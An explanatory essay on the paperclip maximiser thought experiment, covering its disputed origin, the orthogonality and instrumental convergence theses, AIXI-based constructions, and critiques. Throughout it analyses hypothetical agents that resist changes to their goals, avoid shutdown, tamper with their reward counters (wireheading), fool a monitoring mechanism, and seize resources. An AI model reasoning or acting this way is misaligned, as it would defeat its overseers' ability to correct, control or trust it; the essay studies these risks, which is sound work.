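# Paperclip maximisers: whether such agents are possible, and whether they would differ from intelligence maximisers in the long run

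## The thought experiment and the two questions it raises

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined, highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It values companionship, knowledge and even its own survival only as means to more paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, published the example in 2003. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence now commonly use it to illustrate a very capable mind that cares about nothing people care about. Users of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion took place, often call the machine Clippy, after the animated paperclip in older versions of Microsoft Office.

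The thought experiment deliberately uses a dull goal. LessWrong's reference page on the idea, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, says that maximising paperclips suits the purpose because nobody is likely to pursue it in earnest and because it carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Readers who find the machine alarming therefore cannot attribute their alarm to the goal itself.

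### Bostrom's paper

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses paperclips to make two different points. The first is in a list of ways in which a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) would differ from earlier technologies. One difference is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. It seemed "perfectly possible" to Bostrom that a superintelligence could have a sole goal as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. This passage doesn't involve any accident or blunder.

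Bostrom describes the blunder later, when he turns to the risks. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system. The resulting superintelligence transforms first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities. That he wrote of facilities rather than paperclips matters, because an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has reason to build factories before it stockpiles paperclips.

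Between the two passages, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would keep whatever top goal it started with. Suppose its top goal is X, and it considers turning itself into something that wants Y. It would judge this option, like any other, by its current goal, and decline because a future self that wanted Y would do less for X. Bostrom meant this as reassurance that a friendly machine would stay friendly, but the argument does not depend on X being friendly, so it also implies that a paperclip maximiser would keep maximising paperclips. He restricted the argument to agents with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, which he thought humans may not have.

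Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to surpass humans in moral reasoning, at least to the extent that thought and evidence can answer ethical questions. But he thought it could understand ethics and still be motivated by something else entirely, so he put great weight on the designers' choice of its first goal and recommended a philanthropic one.

### Who thought of it first

Bostrom credited nobody for the example, although his notes cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, on two other matters. Yudkowsky has since said that the example was his, and the earliest known public mention is in a message he sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technological change. A commenter on the January 2023 forum post *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* pointed to the message, in which Yudkowsky described the hostile AIs he had in mind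 as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He made the remark in passing, with no set-up and no sign that he was introducing a new idea.

Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden around the end of July that year, four to five months after the message. These dates don't establish who had the idea first, because academics submit conference papers well before they present them, and Bostrom may have written his passage before March. The two men also knew each other's work.

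In Harris and Yudkowsky (2018), *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”*, Harris, a podcast host, asked whether the idea began with Bostrom. Yudkowsky replied that as far as he knew it was his own, but that it could still be Bostrom's. He had asked someone to search the archives of the mailing list where he thought it had started. In February 2023 he offered 200 dollars for an earlier message that he remembered writing, and nobody appears to have produced it. The editors of the LessWrong page have changed the attribution twice, first from Bostrom's paper to conversations between the two men around 2003, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. In the surviving documents, the earlier public mention is Yudkowsky's and the earliest worked-out version is Bostrom's, but it is unclear who had the idea first.

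### A wrong instruction, or a goal nobody chose

The dispute over who first proposed the thought experiment matters because Bostrom and Yudkowsky meant different things by it. In Bostrom's version, the programmers are at fault because they design the goal system wrongly. Yudkowsky told Harris that he was answering somebody who thought people had no business constraining minds smarter than themselves, since such minds would surely create something worthwhile. He worried that the machine would end up with a "randomly rolled" utility function whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. In his version, the builders wanted something else but lacked the technical means to get their goal into the machine and keep it there, so the machine pursued something worthless even on a very generous view of what might have worth.

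He complained in the same conversation that retelling had distorted the story into one about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He argued that the first artificial general intelligence will come out of a research laboratory set up to build one, and that the people there are not foolish enough to ask it for paperclips. He repeated the complaint on Twitter in October 2022. *What’s wrong with the paperclips scenario?* records its writer's bewilderment at this, having met the example everywhere in its familiar form, including in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One reply there described a middle position that many readers probably hold: nobody asks for anything silly, but a machine that does exactly what people say needs extremely precise instructions, and people fail to give them.

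In AI safety terms, Bostrom's version is an outer alignment failure, in which people give the system the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's is an inner alignment failure, in which people aim at one goal but the system's internal processes converge on another. LessWrong's editors adopted his account and renamed their page after "squiggles", the molecular shapes in that account. The documents from 2003 do not quite support this change. The March message mentions paperclips but not molecular shapes, and the inner alignment reading relies on Yudkowsky's later statements. Even so, his version may be the more instructive.

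How a paperclip maximiser comes about doesn't affect whether one could exist, but it almost entirely determines how likely one is. Bostrom's version requires designers who can give their machine a precise goal but give it the wrong one. Yudkowsky's version requires designers to fail to control the goal, and the machine to end up with a single, simple goal anyway, when it might as easily end up with a complicated mix of goals.

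### Goals and utility functions

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve a final goal. For a walker who wants to stand on a summit, reaching the summit is the final goal and buying boots is an instrumental one. If a cable car to the summit opened, the walker might no longer want the boots.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A family planning a holiday might give the seaside 10, the mountains 7 and staying at home 2, and anyone who knew the numbers and the prices could guess the booking. For the paperclip maximiser, Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, spelled the function out: it is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If there are *n* paperclips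 and the first lasts *t*₁ seconds, the second *t*₂ and so on, then

U = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

and the agent takes the action that it expects to give the highest U. It need not find the best of all conceivable actions. It only has to prefer, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips.

Because the agent's utility function is linear, it never has enough paperclips. The trillionth adds as much value as the first. The agent also accepts any gamble with a higher expected value than the certain alternative. For example, it would choose an even chance of three million paperclips over a certain million that last equally long, because the gamble is worth one and a half million in expectation.

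Small changes in the wording of the goal make different agents. Bostrom's machine of 2003 wants to *manufacture* as many paperclips as possible, so on a literal reading it could melt down and remake the same paperclip forever, making progress towards its goal each time. Yudkowsky's formula gives no credit merely for remaking a paperclip. The machine on the LessWrong page wants paperclips in its own collection, so someone else's paperclip doesn't count until the machine acquires it. Most discussions switch between these versions without harm, but the differences could become large over very long periods.

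### Two theses about intelligence and goals

The claim that a very intelligent agent could want only paperclips is an instance of a more general claim, which Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that an agent at any level of intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". The name likens intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, because each can vary without the other. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He left open whether a paperclip maximiser would be fully rational in some richer sense that includes having sensible ends.

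The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom added in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* splits the thesis into a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that, because the goal of making paperclips is tractable, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to itself. Its only difficulty is working out which policies lead to many paperclips, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. Similarly, for any town a road reaches, there could be a driver who wants to go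 there, as in the weak form. The strong form is like adding that a driver who wants to be in the town for its own sake can find the way as well as a taxi driver who is paid to go there.

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would not find this especially hard to reason about. They would work out which policies produced many paperclips, and they would remember to grow food in the meantime. If minds can do this reasoning for pay, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can do it too, and the strong form of the thesis is that it can do so at least as well. The comparison also shows a limit of the thesis, since no payment would help anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and no agent could be good at pursuing that goal.

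Yudkowsky described how the strong form could turn out to be false. It would fail if a paperclip maximiser could avoid seeing that paperclips are pointless only by having a defect of self-understanding that limited its intelligence. It would also fail if working out how to keep wanting paperclips, or how to build successors that want them, involved special difficulties that a kinder agent would not face with its own goals. Both forms require only one design that works, so they can be true even though some designs can care only about functions of their own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to convert to caring about objects in the world. The arguments that such a design exists concern an agent built on purpose.

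The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is Bostrom's claim that some instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, one neighbour may want to open a bakery, another to sail round the world and a third to put a daughter through medical school, but all three will want money and good health. Bostrom's first two examples for artificial agents are survival and protecting the final goal from change, for which he used reasoning like that in his 2003 paper. Later writers have stated parts of the thesis as theorems and proved them under certain conditions.

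### Possible, likely and stable

The first question that the thought experiment raises is whether a paperclip maximiser could exist. This is separate from whether one is likely or would be stable. For example, a coin can land on its edge, but this is unlikely, and the position is not very stable because a bump to the table knocks the coin over. A paperclip maximiser is *possible* if logic and physics allow a design for one. It is *likely* if the ways people or other processes actually produce intelligent agents would often produce one. It is *stable* if, once it exists, it keeps wanting paperclips while it learns, rebuilds itself and meets outside pressure.

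Whether such an agent would be stable and whether one is likely to be built are separate questions. An agent might be possible and stable although nobody ever builds it, and training might often produce agents with a single odd goal that they abandon as soon as they reflect on it. The weak orthogonality thesis concerns only possibility. The strong form also concerns stability, because Yudkowsky counted any special difficulty in keeping the goal as evidence against it. As he pointed out, neither form covers what AI researchers would want to build. Bostrom came close to a claim about likelihood when he wrote that an AI with a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. But being easier to create does not make such an AI likely, since somebody would still have to try to build it or produce it through a particular kind of mistake.

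Orthogonality does not guarantee that every agent's values will stay stable as it becomes smarter. Yudkowsky told Harris that the word "orthogonality" applies poorly to humans, whose values may well change if they become smarter. Some possible agents are like that. He said a paperclip maximiser is not, but this is a claim about a particular kind of agent and needs its own defence.

### Paperclips or intelligence

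The second question is whether, over very long periods, a paperclip maximiser would behave differently from an agent whose final goal is intelligence itself, or from one with many goals. A paperclip maximiser would aim to fill the universe with paperclips and an intelligence maximiser to fill it with minds, but instrumental convergence gives both a reason to increase their intelligence, which makes it less obvious that their behaviour would differ. On the LessWrong account, a paperclip maximiser would work to improve its own intelligence repeatedly, far beyond the human level, because greater intelligence yields more paperclips. During that time, an onlooker would see research, computers and power stations, and perhaps not many paperclips. The same page describes a machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. That machine might convert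 all available mass into the most efficient possible computers, and so look very much like an intelligence maximiser.

The phrase "general intelligence maximiser" is ambiguous. Here, "intelligence maximiser" means an agent whose final goal is to increase its own intelligence or the amount of intelligence in the world. But many people take the phrase to mean a maximiser that *has* general intelligence, and they imagine it being like the intelligent beings they know, who are curious, like company and get bored. An agent like that has several final goals, such as knowledge, company and variety, and is better called a many-goal agent. A paperclip maximiser could be as intelligent as either an intelligence maximiser or a many-goal agent. An intelligence maximiser is also as single-minded as Clippy, and would have a use for friendship only if it made something smarter.

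Someone might find the paperclip maximiser absurd for either of two reasons. They may think paperclips are worthless, in which case an intelligence maximiser should seem better, or they may think a single goal is too few, in which case it should seem no better. The second objection is open to doubt. The computer scientist Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". If he is right, pursuing a single final goal can require many kinds of activity, so the variety of an agent's activity may be a poor guide to how many things it wants.

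## An agent built by design to maximise paperclips

The most direct argument that a paperclip maximiser is possible is a description of how to build one. Suppose a machine can predict how many paperclips would exist after each action open to it. If its builders connect those predictions to its motors so that it always takes the action with the highest number, they have built a paperclip maximiser. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) quotes a version of this argument Yudkowsky gave in 2013. Yudkowsky called the question of which actions lead to how many paperclips "purely epistemic". A forecaster could answer it without liking paperclips.

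### Three ways to spend a month

In a hypothetical case, an agent runs a small workshop and can spend the coming month keeping its old bending machine going, building a second one, or studying metallurgy in the hope of finding a better wire. All the paperclips would last equally long, so it only needs to count them.

| Action | Possible results | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old bending machine | 10,000 for certain | 10,000 |
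| Build a second bending machine | 80% chance of 25,000, 20% chance of none | 20,000 |
| Study metallurgy | 10% chance of 150,000, 90% chance of 5,000 | 19,500 |

For the last column, the machine multiplies the number of paperclips in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. Metallurgy, for example, scores 0.1 × 150,000 + 0.9 × 5,000 = 19,500. The second bending machine scores higher, so the machine builds it. If the chance of a discovery were 15% instead of 10%, metallurgy would score 26,750, and the machine would spend the month on research even though it isn't curious about metals.

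If the builders reverse the final comparison, the agent takes the action that it forecasts will produce the fewest paperclips. It then runs the old bending machine, although its forecasts have not changed. Everything it knows about wire and machinery is in the forecasts, and its goal is in what it counts and whether it picks the highest or lowest total.

This is better evidence for orthogonality than the number of possible minds, which Yudkowsky also cites. He writes that among minds that take a million bits to describe, the claim that at least one has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. A commenter on his essay objected that this argument would equally support the possibility of very capable minds with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Yudkowsky accepted that the argument may be too crude to do more than loosen people's intuitions.

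The workshop example leaves out the hard parts. A real machine has too many possible plans to list, so it has to search for good ones. It also has to forecast accurately in unfamiliar situations and recognise paperclips in its forecasts. Factory scheduling programs do all this in a tiny domain. The dispute is over whether a machine could do it with forecasts that cover science, people and itself.

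### AIXI, a general agent on paper

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical agent that does the forecasting and searching with no limit on computing power. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines it in a one-line formula. At each step k, the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment then returns an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and 0 at all other times. The interaction ends at step m.

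AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight of a whole history is

W = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), summed over every program q that answers the actions a₁ … aₘ with o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ

and AIXI's action at step k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

where the brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. In words, AIXI considers every action, everything the environment might return, its own best next action in each case, and so on to the end of its life. It adds up the rewards along each path, weights them by how plausible the path is, and takes the action with the best weighted total.

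The weights also explain how AIXI learns. Suppose a lever has paid out nine times, and only two programs fit what AIXI has seen. In one, which is 10 bits long, the lever always pays. In the other, which is 13 bits long, the lever stops paying after nine pulls. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives the tenth pull an 8 in 9 chance of paying. If the lever doesn't pay, AIXI discards the shorter program for good.

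AIXI is general because it assumes only that some program can reproduce its environment. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Shane Legg and Hutter used the same average to define a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the top score partly by definition. Its success in any one environment is less certain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports a known result that a badly chosen weighting of programs can leave AIXI following a poor policy forever, and that extra exploration can reduce the problem.

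No computer can run AIXI. To find W, a computer would have to know what infinitely many programs output, and some of these run forever without producing another prediction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that no algorithm can separate the programs that keep predicting from those that stop. Hutter describes AIXI's actions as "limit-computable", meaning a computer can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but has no general way to tell when it has settled. A scaled-down version, MC-AIXI-CTW, does run, and it learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules.

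### Counting paperclips instead of reward

AIXI maximises reward, so it is not yet a paperclip maximiser. If it received one unit of reward for every paperclip a camera recorded, it would maximise what the camera records rather than actual paperclips. Making its utility depend on its whole history of actions and observations helps only a little, because that history still contains only what the agent did and saw.

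Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, moved the reward term inside the sum over programs and replaced it with a utility function U(q, a₁ … aₘ). Each program q is a complete hypothesis about how the world works, so q and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. For the paperclip maximiser, U is the number of paperclips in the world that q describes, including any the agent never sees.

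For this change, Mennen assumed that U has an upper limit, since otherwise the sum might not settle on a finite value. But the utility function in Yudkowsky's definition of the paperclip maximiser is linear and has no such limit. A very short program can describe a world with so many paperclips that their number outweighs the world's low probability. A builder could assume that the universe has room for only so many paperclips, or could replace the count n with something like n/(n + 1,000,000), which always rises but never reaches 1. The second remedy changes which gambles the agent accepts. A certain million paperclips is now worth 0.5, while an even chance of three million or none is worth half of 0.75, or 0.375. The agent would therefore refuse this gamble, which the linear agent would take, although both always want more paperclips.

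A different problem is that an agent that lives forever may have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a prize once, worth 1 − 1/t at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the prize, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is best. A paperclip maximiser that could always gain by building one more factory before making any paperclips would have the same problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events very far in the future can make only a very small difference. Mennen's alternative is to accept any policy whose value is within a tiny margin of the upper limit.

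The largest gap is in U. A program that reproduces the agent's observations is a string of instructions, and no part of it is labelled "paperclip". Mennen's substitution takes one line, but somebody still has to write a U that finds the paperclips in every possible program. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it would not be easy to rework AIXI so that it pursues goals about objects in the world. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor's objections to orthogonality concern this difficulty, and they matter most when the agent learns new physics.

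### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to extend the orthogonality thesis from ideal agents to ones that could exist in the physical world. He defended a restricted form of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The first condition rules out goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. The second rules out wanting to be stupid, but also wanting to be as intelligent as possible. His thesis therefore covers a paperclip maximiser but not an intelligence maximiser that wants to increase its own intelligence.

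He begins with ideal agents. He argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI is the best reward maximiser there is. This argument is incomplete, because an agent that pursues a measurement of the goal is not necessarily pursuing the goal. His other ideal agent is more convincing. A supercomputer outside the universe uses the laws of physics to calculate the future and advises an obedient agent inside. The computer could count paperclips directly, and the agent couldn't tamper with it.

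He then imagines giving an ideal agent of this kind the job of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve the agent's goal. Whatever it designed would be a possible machine, even though the designer is impossible. This shows that some machine is best at bringing about paperclips, at least among machines below a given size, but not that this machine is highly intelligent. If the sceptics are right, the designer's best machine might be mediocre. The designer also cares about the number of paperclips rather than what its machine wants, so it might build a machine that makes paperclips for some other reason. Armstrong's definition of a goal partly answers this second worry, because under it an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points.

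Armstrong next argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm with that goal can exist. It follows that a being with unlimited time and intelligence would fail to design one, as would a highly motivated human society with a million years and vast resources, or any society of aliens. No training by reward or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. Armstrong also counts a society as an algorithm, so the denier must accept that a rich and determined human society could not achieve G itself.

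Armstrong says that these further claims all follow from the first one, so they are not separate pieces of evidence against the denier, but a single counterexample to any of them is enough to refute the first. The claim about human society looks like the easiest to refute, since people who badly wanted paperclips could make a great many. But such a society would probably want them for the sake of something else, which would show that the goal is achievable without showing that anyone intelligent could hold it as a final goal. Nothing on Armstrong's list rules out a milder form of denial, that paperclip maximisers can exist but are always somewhat less efficient than their rivals.

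Armstrong describes ways to build a paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability, assuming that people can build machines that capable at all. If the design has an explicit utility function, builders can set its goal to making paperclips. They could also copy the mind of a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and replace "saving lives" with making paperclips, though he admits this is more speculative. Or they could combine a capable mind whose goal is to survive with a simple monitor that erases it if it makes too few paperclips. Because the mind makes paperclips only to survive, this combination behaves like a paperclip maximiser only while the monitor is hard to fool.

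His best argument about superhuman machines concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If it were attached to a machine of human ability whose goal is to make paperclips, the machine could query it about what would follow from each option, or which plan would produce the most paperclips, and act on the answer. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. This is the same design as the workshop recipe, with a much better forecaster. The argument assumes that the Oracle answers honestly about any subject, and someone who denies that such a maximiser is possible could object that no superintelligent forecaster would be so neutral. But any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own plans, so the objector would have to explain why that ability would fail for questions about paperclips.

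Armstrong claims only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on a machine's goals. He does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines people could build. The Oracle argument supports his claim, but it concerns only whether a paperclip maximiser is possible, not how often builders would want one or whether training would produce one.

### A million dollars per paperclip

Yudkowsky's alien offer supports the weak thesis because the answers people would work out for the money are facts about wire, factories and politics, which don't depend on why anyone is asking. A possible agent could therefore act on the same answers because it wants paperclips. So far, the argument concerns only whether such an agent could exist. Yudkowsky then claims that it could do at least as well as an equally intelligent agent working for the money, which means that wanting paperclips for their own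 sake would be no handicap.

Critics who expect Clippy to be at a disadvantage usually argue that it lacks curiosity, so it would study paperclips, ignore electromagnetism and be overtaken by a more inquisitive rival. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who says this has identified a better way to make paperclips, which is to study electromagnetism, and that an agent as intelligent as the critic would notice it too. It would do the research for the same reason that the workshop machine might study metallurgy. This reply is good when the benefits of curiosity are foreseeable, but weaker when they come from inquiries that nobody could have justified beforehand. Even then, an agent can learn from the history of science that such inquiries often prove useful, and set aside resources for them.

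The claim that there is no handicap also requires the agent to keep wanting paperclips as it rebuilds itself. The alien offer does not test this, because people could take the money for a thousand years without ever having to preserve a desire for paperclips as they reflected on it.

### The agent that seizes its counter

Suppose the workshop machine has a fourth option: altering its counter to read one million while making no paperclips. A machine that picks the option with the highest predicted reading would alter the counter, because 1,000,000 is more than 20,000. People in the field call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

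In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to change what it observes. An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than p, and leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), so the agent will use the box at the latest when p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

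Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not help if the goal is defined on observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent prefers early success, so it fakes the observations that count as success whenever this is quicker than earning them. Their prediction-seeking agent makes its own observations predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids faking its observations, because it learns nothing from those it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

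An agent that captures its counter was never a paperclip maximiser, because its goal was a high reading. The result therefore rules out many of the easiest ways to follow the recipe, but it doesn't refute the recipe itself. A designer can avoid the problem by making the machine choose actions according to the number of paperclips in its model of the world. Altering the counter then scores zero, so the machine builds its second bending machine instead. For the same reason, it doesn't tamper with its model, because its present model correctly predicts that it would make fewer paperclips if it later relied on a model that overstated their number.

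Mennen concluded that an agent with this kind of utility function is in no danger of wireheading. That holds only if the function picks out paperclips. If the builders define a paperclip as anything that an image-recognition program accepts, the machine may fill warehouses with some easily made pattern that it accepts. Bill Hibbard, who also favours goals defined on the model, points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the model has to be accurate. But he adds that an inaccurate model causes simpler failures than wireheading, just as somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

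### Only a million paperclips

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a target such as a million paperclips need not limit what the machine does, even if a cautious builder chose it expecting the machine to stop there. If the machine's utility is 1 when at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is the probability that it has reached the target.

A machine built to make at least a million paperclips might have made a million but be only 99% sure of the count, because its scanner may have counted some of them twice. Making a thousand spares would raise the probability that it has met its goal to 99.9%, and guarding the warehouse would raise it to 99.99%. Switching itself off would leave it at 99%. Each further gain is smaller than the last, but the machine values nothing else, so it has no reason to stop or to leave other people's steel alone. Changing the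 goal to exactly a million would only shift its effort from making spares to recounting and guarding, because a machine that weighs evidence properly never becomes completely certain.

Builders can make such a machine stop, but they have to specify more than a target number of paperclips. One option is to subtract utility for effort. If each day's work subtracts 0.0001 units of utility, raising the probability of reaching the target from 99% to 99.9% is worth up to 90 days of work, and the next improvement, to 99.99%, is worth up to nine. The one after that is worth less than a day, so the machine won't attempt it if it takes a full day. The penalty has to cover everything, though, because a machine penalised only for its own working days has a reason to build a second machine to do the work. Builders could instead tell the machine to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success.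 It would then have no reason to look for a more extreme plan, but it could still accept an extreme plan if it happened to find that one first. Builders could also set a deadline, so that only the paperclips existing at noon on Friday count. The machine can't affect that count after the deadline, but until then it has all the same incentives.

So a modest-looking request can produce much of the behaviour of a paperclip maximiser. Such behaviour is therefore somewhat more likely than the silliness of the original goal suggests, but only in machines that maximise expected utility.

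### Limited computing power

The construction proves that a paperclip maximiser is possible in principle, given unlimited computing power and a utility function that can find paperclips in the machine's model. It doesn't prove that a highly intelligent one could run on a physical computer, because AIXI's intelligence comes from calculations that no computer can finish. *From AGI to ASI* treats the practical approximations as a sign that measured intelligence can rise steadily with more computing power and data. But approximations such as MC-AIXI-CTW pursue reward, so they are evidence that general learning can be scaled down, but not that goals about the outside world can be.

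A limited agent also can't keep its forecasts as separate from its goal as the workshop machine does, because it has to choose which questions to think about and which experiments to run, and those choices depend on what it wants. Yudkowsky acknowledges this but argues from instrumental convergence that if physics and engineering are useful for almost any goal, a paperclip maximiser will choose much the same research as anyone else.

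The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, thought that 99% confidence in orthogonality was far too high if the claim covers how efficiently agents can pursue any goal, as well as whether such agents can exist. He suggested three possible sources of inefficiency. The most useful learning methods may be built around the agent's own sensory data, so that turning them towards outside objects takes a constant fraction of its resources. An agent may have to keep working to stop its internal processes from promoting themselves instead of its goal. A goal may also have to shape behaviour at many levels, which would make complicated goals take more resources to pursue than simple ones. He thought human values were more likely to lose out than paperclips.

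By early 2017, researchers had specified agents that could reason about their own design and keep any goal their builders chose, but the computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements the agents considered. Yudkowsky argues that nobody has found a reason why faster versions should be possible for agents with kind goals but not for paperclip maximisers. This rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks paperclips are a special case, although an algorithm that slow is a long way from a working machine.

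The disagreement is mostly about the size of the handicap. Christiano sketched a race between two projects whose productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two either way. A project with a 5% handicap would still come out ahead about 48% of the time. A handicap of that size would refute the strictest form of strong orthogonality, but a paperclip maximiser would still be possible. Christiano also warned that people easily describe an approach as 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. With a handicap that large, a paperclip maximiser could only be a very slow or very stupid machine.

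## A paperclip maximiser that reflects on its own goal

The workshop machine compares ways to make paperclips but never considers whether paperclips are worth making. A machine that could think about anything could consider this too, and many people expect that it would then stop making them. They think anything intelligent enough to cover a planet in paperclip factories must also be able to see that doing so is pointless. If no highly intelligent mind could see this and still want paperclips, then a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible. If such a mind could exist but would eventually reflect on its goal and give it up, then it is possible but unstable.

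### Judging a new goal by the old one

In a well-known example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows that if he took it he would kill, and that he would then be glad to have taken it. He refuses anyway, because he is making the choice now, and now he doesn't want anyone to die. (The philosopher Nick Land's version, in which the pill would also make Gandhi far more intelligent, matters more for agents that value intelligence itself.)

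Bostrom (2003) applies the same reasoning to machines, arguing that a superintelligence would keep its top goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser runs a factory and considers rewriting itself to want thumbtacks instead.

| Choice | Resulting paperclips | Resulting thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep wanting paperclips | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to wanting thumbtacks | 20,000 | 1,500,000 |

The 20,000 paperclips are those the factory would finish before the agent refitted it. The agent still wants paperclips when it chooses, so it judges the options only by the middle column and keeps its goal. A thumbtack maximiser would judge them by the last column and favour the switch, but none exists at that point.

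Bostrom calls this kind of goal preservation "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, not to instrumental ones such as buying steel wire, and only to changes that the agent foresees and can prevent. A copying error or a badly tested upgrade could still change the agent's final goal by accident.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. Abandoning the goal isn't a failure of this kind, because the agent then no longer has the goal. This may be right about what rationality requires in general, but it makes little difference to a machine that picks the action leading to the most paperclips over the lifetime of the universe. Before changing its goal, that machine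 compares the 20,000 paperclips that would result from the change with the 1,000,000 that would result from keeping the goal. An agent that cared only about this afternoon's paperclips would have much less reason to protect its goal.

### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for AI risk relies on two notions of intelligence. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

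Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the claim about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. In the claim about human control, it means general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human abilities and more, including the ability to examine goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this and decide to do something else, so Müller and Cannon expect that a generally intelligent machine could too.

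Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence alone would make a machine dangerous. A chess program can play far better than any human without any information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to take account of things outside the game, such as its need for electricity or the possibility of bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. If a machine can consider the wider situation as the general does, they see no reason why it would not also ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

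Müller and Cannon illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI risk readily suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they seem not to suppose that it could think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. The distinction between these thoughts looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

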